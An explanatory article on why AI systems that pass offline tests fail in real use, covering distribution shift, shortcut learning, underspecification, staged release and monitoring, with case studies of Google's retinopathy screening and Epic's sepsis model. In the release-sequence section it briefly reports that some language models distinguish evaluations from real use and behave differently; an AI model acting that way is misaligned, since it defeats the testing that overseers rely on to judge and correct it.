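# Why AI systems that pass their tests fail in real use: robustness, safety and fairness after deployment

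## What changes when an AI system leaves the laboratory

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it on examples that have known answers and were kept out of training, and they count how often it gets them right. The score measures performance on examples of that kind, collected in that way. Once a hospital, a police force or a few million people start using the system, it receives inputs that the test didn't include, and people act on its outputs in ways that the test didn't cover.

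When an AI system is put into real use, its performance sometimes holds up, sometimes drops for everyone, and sometimes holds up for most people but collapses for a few. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Researchers have several explanations for this gap, most of them older than today's chatbots. Distinguishing between them matters because failures that look alike from the outside can need quite different fixes.

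### Robustness, safety and fairness

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from those of its training and tests. Developers measure it before release by deliberately changing the test conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic method, which is to build a second test set that differs from the first in a known way, such as blurred photographs or images from another type of camera, and compare the two scores. External validation goes further by testing the system at sites, or on people, that the developer did not use to build it. NIST, the American standards agency, asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

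Fairness is measured by differences between groups of people in a system's error rates or in the decisions it gives them. The simplest check is to split the test set by group and score each part separately. Another is to change only one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and see whether the output changes. A system can be both robust and unfair. For example, it may perform consistently across hospitals but miss the same large share of one group's illnesses at each of them.

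Safety in use is harder to measure because the harm happens later and depends on what people do with the output. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how safety engineers assess it. The engineers list how a component could contribute to harm, turn each item into a testable requirement, and assemble the evidence into a written argument called the safety case. That argument holds only for a stated range of conditions, the "operational design domain". Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. The safety case does not cover Chinese signs, which lie outside the domain. Rare European signs lie inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples of them. The detector may also fail on other signs because of how engineers tuned the training, even if the images were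 good.

### Distribution shift

When engineers randomly split a dataset into training and test sets, both sets follow the same distribution. The test score therefore estimates how well the system will perform on more data from the same source, but it does not guarantee similar performance on data from any other source.

Write *x* for the input a system receives (a photograph, a patient's record) and *y* for the outcome it should predict. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reviewed a literature in which almost every author had a private name for the same problem, and proposed one definition. Distribution shift, or "dataset shift" in their wording, occurs when

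P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*).

The joint distribution can be written as either P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) or P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*), where the bar means "given". The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

**Changed inputs** (covariate shift) occur when the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes but the relation between inputs and correct outputs, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Unexpectedly heavy fog, a loosening camera mount, or driving an American car on British roads also change the inputs. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same in all these cases. A model that had learned the true relation for all inputs would still work, but real models approximate it well only where they had plenty of training data.

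**Changed base rates**, also called prior probability shift or label shift, occur when P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, a disease may look the same as before, but a smaller share of patients have it.

**Concept shift**, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and outcome: P(*y* | *x*) changes while P(*x*) stays the same. Suppose doctors revise the definition of a disease, so that patients whose records look exactly as before now count as ill. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this as the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) explains that it is hard because P(*y* | *x*) is what a predictive model tries to estimate. Concept shift is also the hardest kind to notice, since the incoming data look normal.

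Real deployments can mix these kinds of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such mixtures were rare and called them impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only one of the first two kinds is often inadequate for common tasks. It also points out that nobody can make meaningful predictions on the new data without some assumption about the shift. Somebody therefore has to decide what has stayed fixed, and that decision can be wrong.

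A shift can also occur without any change in the world. If the developer collected data from whoever was easiest to reach, the people who use the system on its first day already differ from the people in the test set.

### The same test at two base rates

A change in base rates can do a lot of damage even when the system itself works exactly as before. For example, two clinics might each give 1,000 people a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags 90% of the people who have the condition and clears 90% of those who do not, so its false positive rate is 10%.

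| Per 1,000 people | Clinic where 30% have the condition | Clinic where 3% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 300 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 27 |
| Do not have it | 700 | 970 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 270 of 340 (79%) | 27 of 124 (22%) |

With *p* for the base rate, the share of positive results that are right is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). At the second clinic the healthy so outnumber the sick that a tenth of them swamps nearly all the true cases. Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so a developer who reported only accuracy would see no difference, while staff at the second clinic would find nearly four alarms in five to be false. (Negative results get more trustworthy: 95% of them are right at the first clinic and 99.7% at the second.)

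Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found gaps of this size in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% of those from Indiana. For the imaginary test above, 82% of positive results would be correct at Mount Sinai and about 10% at the NIH.

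This is the easiest kind of shift to handle. Anyone who knows the new base rate can recompute what a positive result means or move the system's alarm threshold. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new setting. If the cases at the new clinic are also milder, the test will miss more of them, and adjusting for the base rate will not be enough.

### Shortcuts

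Some systems fail at a new site because they never learned the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a common name to such failures, which different fields had been reporting separately. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in the training photographs.

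In one toy example, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been sorting by position. It could also have sorted the training pictures by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed which of these rules people intended.

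The X-ray study shows the same thing with patients. Zech and colleagues trained a model on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its scores within each hospital are perhaps more telling, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for the NIH alone. The high joint score came largely from distinguishing the hospitals. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled data, and a separate network identified the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

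The researchers then built artificial groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model's score at the two hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. So the extra accuracy came from how the researchers had mixed the data. The Indiana figures rest on only 39 pneumonia images, so their margins of error are wide, and models trained at a single hospital showed no clear loss there. In three of five comparisons, models performed better at the hospitals where they were trained than at outside hospitals.

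A larger test set drawn the same way would not have exposed the problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that a random split can leave the same artefact in both the training and test data.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that training the same model again on the same data often does not reproduce the same defect, which suggests that shortcuts are not the only cause. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on the ordinary test.

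The paper introduces the idea with the example of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how readily the disease spreads and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so countless pairs of β and D fit them equally well. Those pairs can produce forecasts of peak infections that differ by orders of magnitude.

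In the neural network experiments, researchers trained many copies of a model that differed only in arbitrary choices, typically the random numbers that set the starting point. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its rank on the damaged images. A larger model with far more prior training scored better throughout, but its copies still showed this spread.

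The same thing happened with systems closer to use. Ten copies of a model that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in the size of their performance gap between skin types, although this result was exploratory. A hundred copies of a language model had nearly the same accuracy at judging how similar two sentences are, but their tendency to associate professions with men or women correlated with American employment statistics at anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

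Evidence from the field about a released AI system applies only to the particular trained copy that people used. If a team retrains the system, even with the same code and data, the result is a new system in the respects that the ordinary test does not cover.

### Groups inside an average

A single score can also mislead when nothing has changed between testing and use. A system that is right 97% of the time for nine users in ten and 77% of the time for the tenth is right 95% of the time overall (0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95), but the smaller group's error rate is nearly eight times as high (23% against 3%). *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this "distributional concealment" and lists it as one of three recurring causes of trouble in 28 deployments where systems did well on benchmarks but did not prove useful.

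The remedy is to report each group's results separately, which is often difficult. If a group supplies only 100 of 1,000 test cases, a measured 77% for that group could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 69% to 85%. D'Amour and colleagues had this problem with their skin images, where one skin type had 2,619 test cases and another had 109, too few to characterise reliably. Separate reporting also works only for groups that somebody thought to record.

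If the two columns of the table described two groups of people at a single clinic, the test would have the same error rates for both groups and would be fair by that measure. Yet a positive result would be right 79% of the time for one group and 22% of the time for the other. Testing can't settle whether this difference is unfair, because that depends on whether one thinks people are owed equal error rates or equally reliable positive results.

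### Right once and right every time

The scores so far count single answers, but someone who builds a routine on top of a language model needs the right answer on every call. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between getting one answer right and getting every answer right. The Google team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three equally difficult variants that change the names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these runs to calculate the chance that one answer is right and the chance that sixteen answers, four to each question in a family, are all right.

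The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter count. Small differences between models also became large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 on the sixteen.

Part of this happens because small error rates compound. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time, as Astra was, would get sixteen in a row right only 70% of the time. Astra did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from answers that varied between runs. A tester who asks each question once can catch the repeatable errors but may miss the intermittent ones, which users may then encounter.

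Even repeatable failures are easy to miss. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong runs out of several hundred. Longer reasoning helped a great deal with symbols and text but very little with pictures, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

These percentages do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already answered wrongly. People also made mistakes, solving 91% of the original questions on a single try, and nobody measured them on sixteen tries. The size of the gap between the two ways of counting is the finding that should carry over to other settings.

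### The usual release sequence

Developers respond to all this by expanding a system's exposure to real use in stages. Practice varies a good deal (a medical device can't be changed overnight the way a chatbot can), but the usual order for online software is as follows.

*Offline evaluation* comes first. The developer scores the system on fixed sets of examples, without real users. This costs little and is repeatable, and the split by group and the deliberately altered test sets belong at this stage. It has all the weaknesses described above. Another is that some recent language models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

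The next stage is *expert testing*, in which doctors, security specialists or experienced testers use the system freely and try to make it fail. They find problems that nobody wrote a test for, but there are few of them and they are not typical users.

In an *A/B test*, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users and compares the results with those of the old version. Random assignment makes the comparison sound, since the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But the test measures only what the company can count within days or weeks, such as how often people come back, so it misses slow harms and harms to people who are not users. The result is also usually an average, which can hide worse results for some groups of users.

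A *staged rollout* releases a change to a small share of users and widens it if nothing goes wrong. It can reveal rarer failures than an offline test because it covers many more conversations. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an offline test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including even one case. A rollout that covers 100,000 conversations should produce around ten, though someone still has to recognise them as failures.

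*Post-deployment monitoring* tracks a system's inputs, outputs and effects for as long as people use it. Inputs are easy to monitor, because software can compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when they diverge. This comparison misses changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Detecting those requires the true outcomes, which may arrive months later or never. Counts of complaints or accidents also need careful interpretation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a system with more users has more chances to fail, so a raw count means little unless one knows how much the system was used, under what conditions, and who decided which events to record.

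*Rollback*, returning users to an earlier version, is the last resort. The old version has to be ready to run, and somebody needs the authority to order the switch. Hodge and colleagues want developers of safety-critical systems to settle such matters before deployment, in an update strategy that specifies the immediate response to an alert and the steps to repair the fault. Rollback works well against a bad update, but it cannot undo decisions people have already made on the system's advice. If the problem comes from a change in the world, the earlier version will receive the same changed data.

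## Google's eye-disease screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the disease early, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes who have noticed no symptoms. In 2016 researchers at Google built a deep-learning model that graded these photographs about as well as eye doctors, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. The system, ARDA (Automated Retinal Disease Assessment), received the European CE mark for medical devices in 2018.

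Thailand had an obvious use for automated screening. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) reports that the country had 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where the others practised. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 to reach 60% of diabetic patients, but it reached fewer than half each year, partly because too few people were trained to read the retinal photographs.

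Nurses took the pictures. In interviews for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) learned that most nurses could tell when an eye looked abnormal but not how serious the disease was. The nurses emailed normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and results typically came back one to two weeks later. The new system was meant to give an answer within ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic.

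### The test on archived photographs

Raumviboonsuk and colleagues first validated the model externally on 29,943 photographs of 7,517 patients from the screening programme's archives. The patients came from all 13 Thai health regions, and the photographs were taken with cameras from six manufacturers. In each region, a grader from the programme (an ophthalmologist, a nurse or a technician) graded the same images as the model. Retinal specialists from Thailand, India and the United States settled the disagreements that affected whether a patient needed a referral.

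The model detected 97% of the images with disease serious enough for referral, against 74% for the human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.7% against 98.2%. Individual graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 95%, and the graders at both extremes were ophthalmologists. Of 398 images showing the most advanced form of the disease, in which fragile new vessels grow on the retina, the model would have cleared 18 and the graders 56.

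When the model and the grader agreed, the researchers usually treated their answer as correct, so they would have missed most errors that both made. Specialists checked a sample of these answers and agreed with about 96% of them, which suggests that the effect was small.

All these figures come from 25,326 "gradable" images, meaning images clear enough to judge. The model estimates image quality as well as disease, and the researchers excluded every image that either the model or the human grader had rejected as unclear.

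| Images judged for retinopathy | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 25,348 | 1,765 |
| Grader rejected | 1,239 | 1,591 |

The study excluded 4,595 images, or 15% of the total. The model alone rejected 3,356, about 11%. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how well the model reads clear photographs, because nobody can mark an answer right or wrong if the specialists can't see the retina either. But a clinic still has to decide what to do with a patient whose photograph is unusable. The researchers allowed for 20% of images being unusable when they calculated how many patients they needed. In a study of archived images, researchers can make up for unusable images by collecting more.

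The model was usually right to reject an image for retinopathy, but for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, it often rejected images that a specialist could have used. The model assesses image quality separately for each condition, and specialists reviewed about a thousand disputed images for each. For retinopathy, the grader had accepted and the model had rejected 603 of these images, and the specialists agreed with the model on 547 (91%). For macular oedema, there were 689 such images, and the specialists found 493 (72%) readable.

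### Eleven clinics

Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and colleagues then studied how nurses used the system with patients. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, observed eye screenings and interviewed the nurses. The work ran alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy, in which patients had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

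MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in the clinics. That is about twice the rate in the archive, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable because nurses sometimes photographed an eye again after a rejection. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. A bright room also makes the pupil narrow, so less of the camera's light reaches the retina and parts of the picture come out dark. These conditions changed the system's inputs, in the sense used in the previous section, without changing the disease.

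Slow internet connections caused a separate problem in several clinics, because the software had to upload each photograph to a remote server for grading. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning. By the nurse's account, the clinic screened only ten people in the first two hours, which meant the camera was idle most of the time.

When the system rejected a picture, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. It also frustrated nurses who saw no sign of disease in the picture and thought the trip was unnecessary. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

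### How a safety rule moved costs onto patients

The rejection rule was meant to protect patients. If a blur hides part of the retina, a result of "no disease" could lead to someone losing their sight, so the cautious choice is to give no result and refer the patient. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers set the quality threshold to favour diagnostic accuracy, so that only better images reached the part of the system that grades disease.

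By a rough calculation, rejected photographs cause about six times as many unnecessary trips as wrong readings do. Suppose 1,000 people each have one photograph taken, and 12% of them have disease that needs a referral, as in the Thai archive. Suppose also that the system rejects 21% of the photographs regardless of disease, and reads the others as accurately as it read the archive. It then refers 210 people because of an unclear picture, about 185 of whom don't have referable disease. Among the other 790, it correctly refers 92 and wrongly refers 30. Only the wrong readings lower the system's specificity, so a developer who raised the quality threshold could improve the published accuracy while sending more healthy people on unnecessary trips.

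Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing product, objected to the idea behind the rule. He told MIT Technology Review that doctors disagree about difficult cases all the time, and that an AI system should fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of simply rejecting it. Whether an image is good enough is also a matter of judgement. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) notes that clinicians' answers depend on their experience and their usual working conditions.

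The archive study counted rejected images, but no accuracy test could have shown that a rejection meant a day's lost work, that nurses would edit pictures to avoid one, or that a slow connection would keep patients waiting. In the interviews, several nurses also said that doctors dismissed their readings, and they hoped the system's results would prove them right. Others hoped to become better at reading the photographs themselves. These aims differed somewhat from what the designers had been measuring, and a rejected image did not help with either of them.

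The observers also saw benefits when the system did give a result, because nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

### Accuracy held up

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the prospective results. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the researchers assessed 7,940 patients for inclusion at nine primary care sites, and 7,651 were eligible for the analysis. The system gave its readings and referral advice in real time. Regional retinal specialists also read every image as a precaution, and a separate panel of specialists provided the reference answers.

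The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying retinopathy or macular oedema that threatened a patient's vision, against 93.5% for the regional specialists, a difference that could easily be chance. It missed fewer cases than they did, with a sensitivity of 91.4% against 84.8%, and its specificity was almost the same (95.4% against 95.5%). The specialists were more highly trained than many of the human readers in the archive study, which made this a harder comparison. The system's sensitivity was lower than the 97% in the archive study, but that figure also counted moderate disease, so the drop does not by itself show that the model had got worse.

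These results are compatible with everything Beede's team saw. Sensitivity and specificity are the same whether a result takes ten minutes or two hours, and they don't account for the patient's journey. The study also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed at all. It referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, unclear images or poor eyesight. In a country short of specialists, referring almost a third of the people screened can overload the next clinic even if nearly all the readings are correct.

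In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted that the system was accurate but called its practical advantages "implied but unproven". The study had not shown that immediate results made patients more likely to attend a referral. Nor had it shown that the system saved staff time, and it could hardly have done so while specialists were still reading every picture. Yuan and Lee also warned that, however good the screening was, patients might find no specialist care available after a referral.

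### What changed, and where the system is now

During the field study, Google's team changed the rule for rejected images. Eye specialists now reviewed each one alongside the patient's medical records, and the patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede reported that this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety. The change was sensible, but it returned work to the specialists whose shortage was the reason for using AI, and these patients did not get an immediate result. The team also discussed training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle poorer images.

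The connection problem was harder for Google to fix. Yuan and Lee wrote in 2022 that slow internet and camera trouble still had no validated solutions. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, called the need for a good connection impractical and suggested models that run offline. The review praised the field study's candour but noted that Google had funded all its published work in Thailand and India and had employed or paid most of the authors.

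The best evidence on routine use comes from India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals had used the system to screen more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu by 2025. Brant and colleagues, a team mostly from Google and Aravind, took random samples of images roughly every three months between 2019 and 2023 and had American ophthalmologists grade them. Among 4,537 images from 45 sites, the system's sensitivity for the two most severe grades of retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It gave a few severe cases too mild a grade, but still flagged all 146 for referral. (Zero misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, and the team kept only images on which three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest.)

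The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The system's rejection rate was close to that in the Thai clinics, even though staff in India could take up to three photographs of each eye and use drops to widen the pupil if none was clear. The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. The sensitivity and specificity figures don't include this fairness gap because they cover only gradable images. The ophthalmologists also rejected more pictures of older people, so much of the gap may come from cloudier eyes and pupils that widen less. The threshold is adjustable, and Brant and colleagues suggest that each institution could choose its own.

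Use in Thailand appears to have remained much smaller. In October 2024 Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* reported over 600,000 screenings worldwide, about the same as the figure for Tamil Nadu alone. Google was then licensing the model to three companies, which still needed local approvals and aimed to provide six million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Thailand's share of that target would be about one million, according to Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*. The Thai health ministry has a larger target for retinal screening with AI, which is not tied to Google's model. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that aims to raise the number of people screened from two million to four million, according to Sanook's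 *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026).

A trial in Tanzania provides evidence on whether immediate results get more patients to a specialist. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that the trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, half of whom received AI-supported screening and half standard screening. Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the others. Attendance was almost twice as high in the AI group, but nearly two-thirds of the patients referred after AI screening had still not seen a specialist by then.

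## Epic's sepsis warnings in American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly. The model's accuracy was in doubt, unlike that of Google's system in the Thai clinics, where the trouble came from the arrangements around the system.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early tend to do better, so a warning even a few hours before diagnosis could help.

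Epic Systems makes software for electronic health records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

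Epic's sepsis model came with its record software, so customers did not need a separate product. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without first validating them on their own patients. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

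### The validation at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

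The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The researchers counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, the hospital's threshold. They reported the numbers of septic patients, missed cases and alerts, and the other counts can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
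| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the septic patients, and 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the scores contained some information, but not much.

Many of the correct alerts were of no use to doctors. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Counting false alarms, the model raised 38 alerts for each such patient. Doctors also did reasonably well without the model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics.

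A high rate of false alarms leads to alert fatigue, in which staff who have dismissed many false alerts begin to dismiss correct ones too. Some false alarms are unavoidable at a base rate of 7%. Even the imaginary test from the first section would be right in only about 39% of its alerts here.

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign to charge for treatment. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and looked only at scores from before the patient met those criteria. One of the researchers called the billing definition "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

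Results from other hospitals were closer to Michigan's figure than to Epic's. The systematic review pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Chance could not explain nearly all of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

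### Reading the doctors' suspicions

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. Those orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses to calculate its score, and antibiotics were among its inputs. The score can therefore rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, much as the pneumonia model in the first section scored well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

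Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each stay the highest score it had reached by a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
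| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The good result in the first row includes scores from after the patient had become septic. In the last row, which covers the period when doctors would have learned something new from a warning, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so random alerts would have a success rate of about 5%. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the criteria were met.

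Part of the drop comes from having less data earlier in a stay, rather than from the model copying doctors. The median record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which is consistent with it having relied on the orders.

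The scoring method may also have made the result in the last row look slightly worse than it should. A patient who never develops sepsis can have days to reach a high score, while a septic patient's scores stop counting at the first order, often within hours of arrival. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5, but not why the model did worse than the comparison model, which was scored the same way.

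### The pandemic

The mix of hospital patients changed within weeks in spring 2020, as COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it.

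Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the number of patients had fallen by 35%. Even if the total had stayed at 953 alerts a day, the fall in patient numbers would have raised the percentage to 14%. But the total also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, so staff had more alerts to handle as well as sicker patients.

At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had pointed to a bacterial infection might now mean a virus. One of the letter's authors chaired the hospital committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

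Nobody measured the model's accuracy in those weeks, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts might have had limited use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

### Watching for drift

At Michigan, nurses noticed the change and complained. Hospitals have a few ways to detect such changes without relying on complaints, but each misses some.

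The most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. This requires the true outcomes, called labels, which arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical outcomes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the delay for a system that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. An alarm triggered by a drop in precision went off several steps late when labels took a week to arrive, and never went off when they took a month. However, the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so a month's delay left the detector with hardly any labels.

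Sepsis labels usually come sooner, but the alerts can distort them. Under Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore make the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. But if early treatment prevents organ damage, a useful alert may be recorded as a false one.

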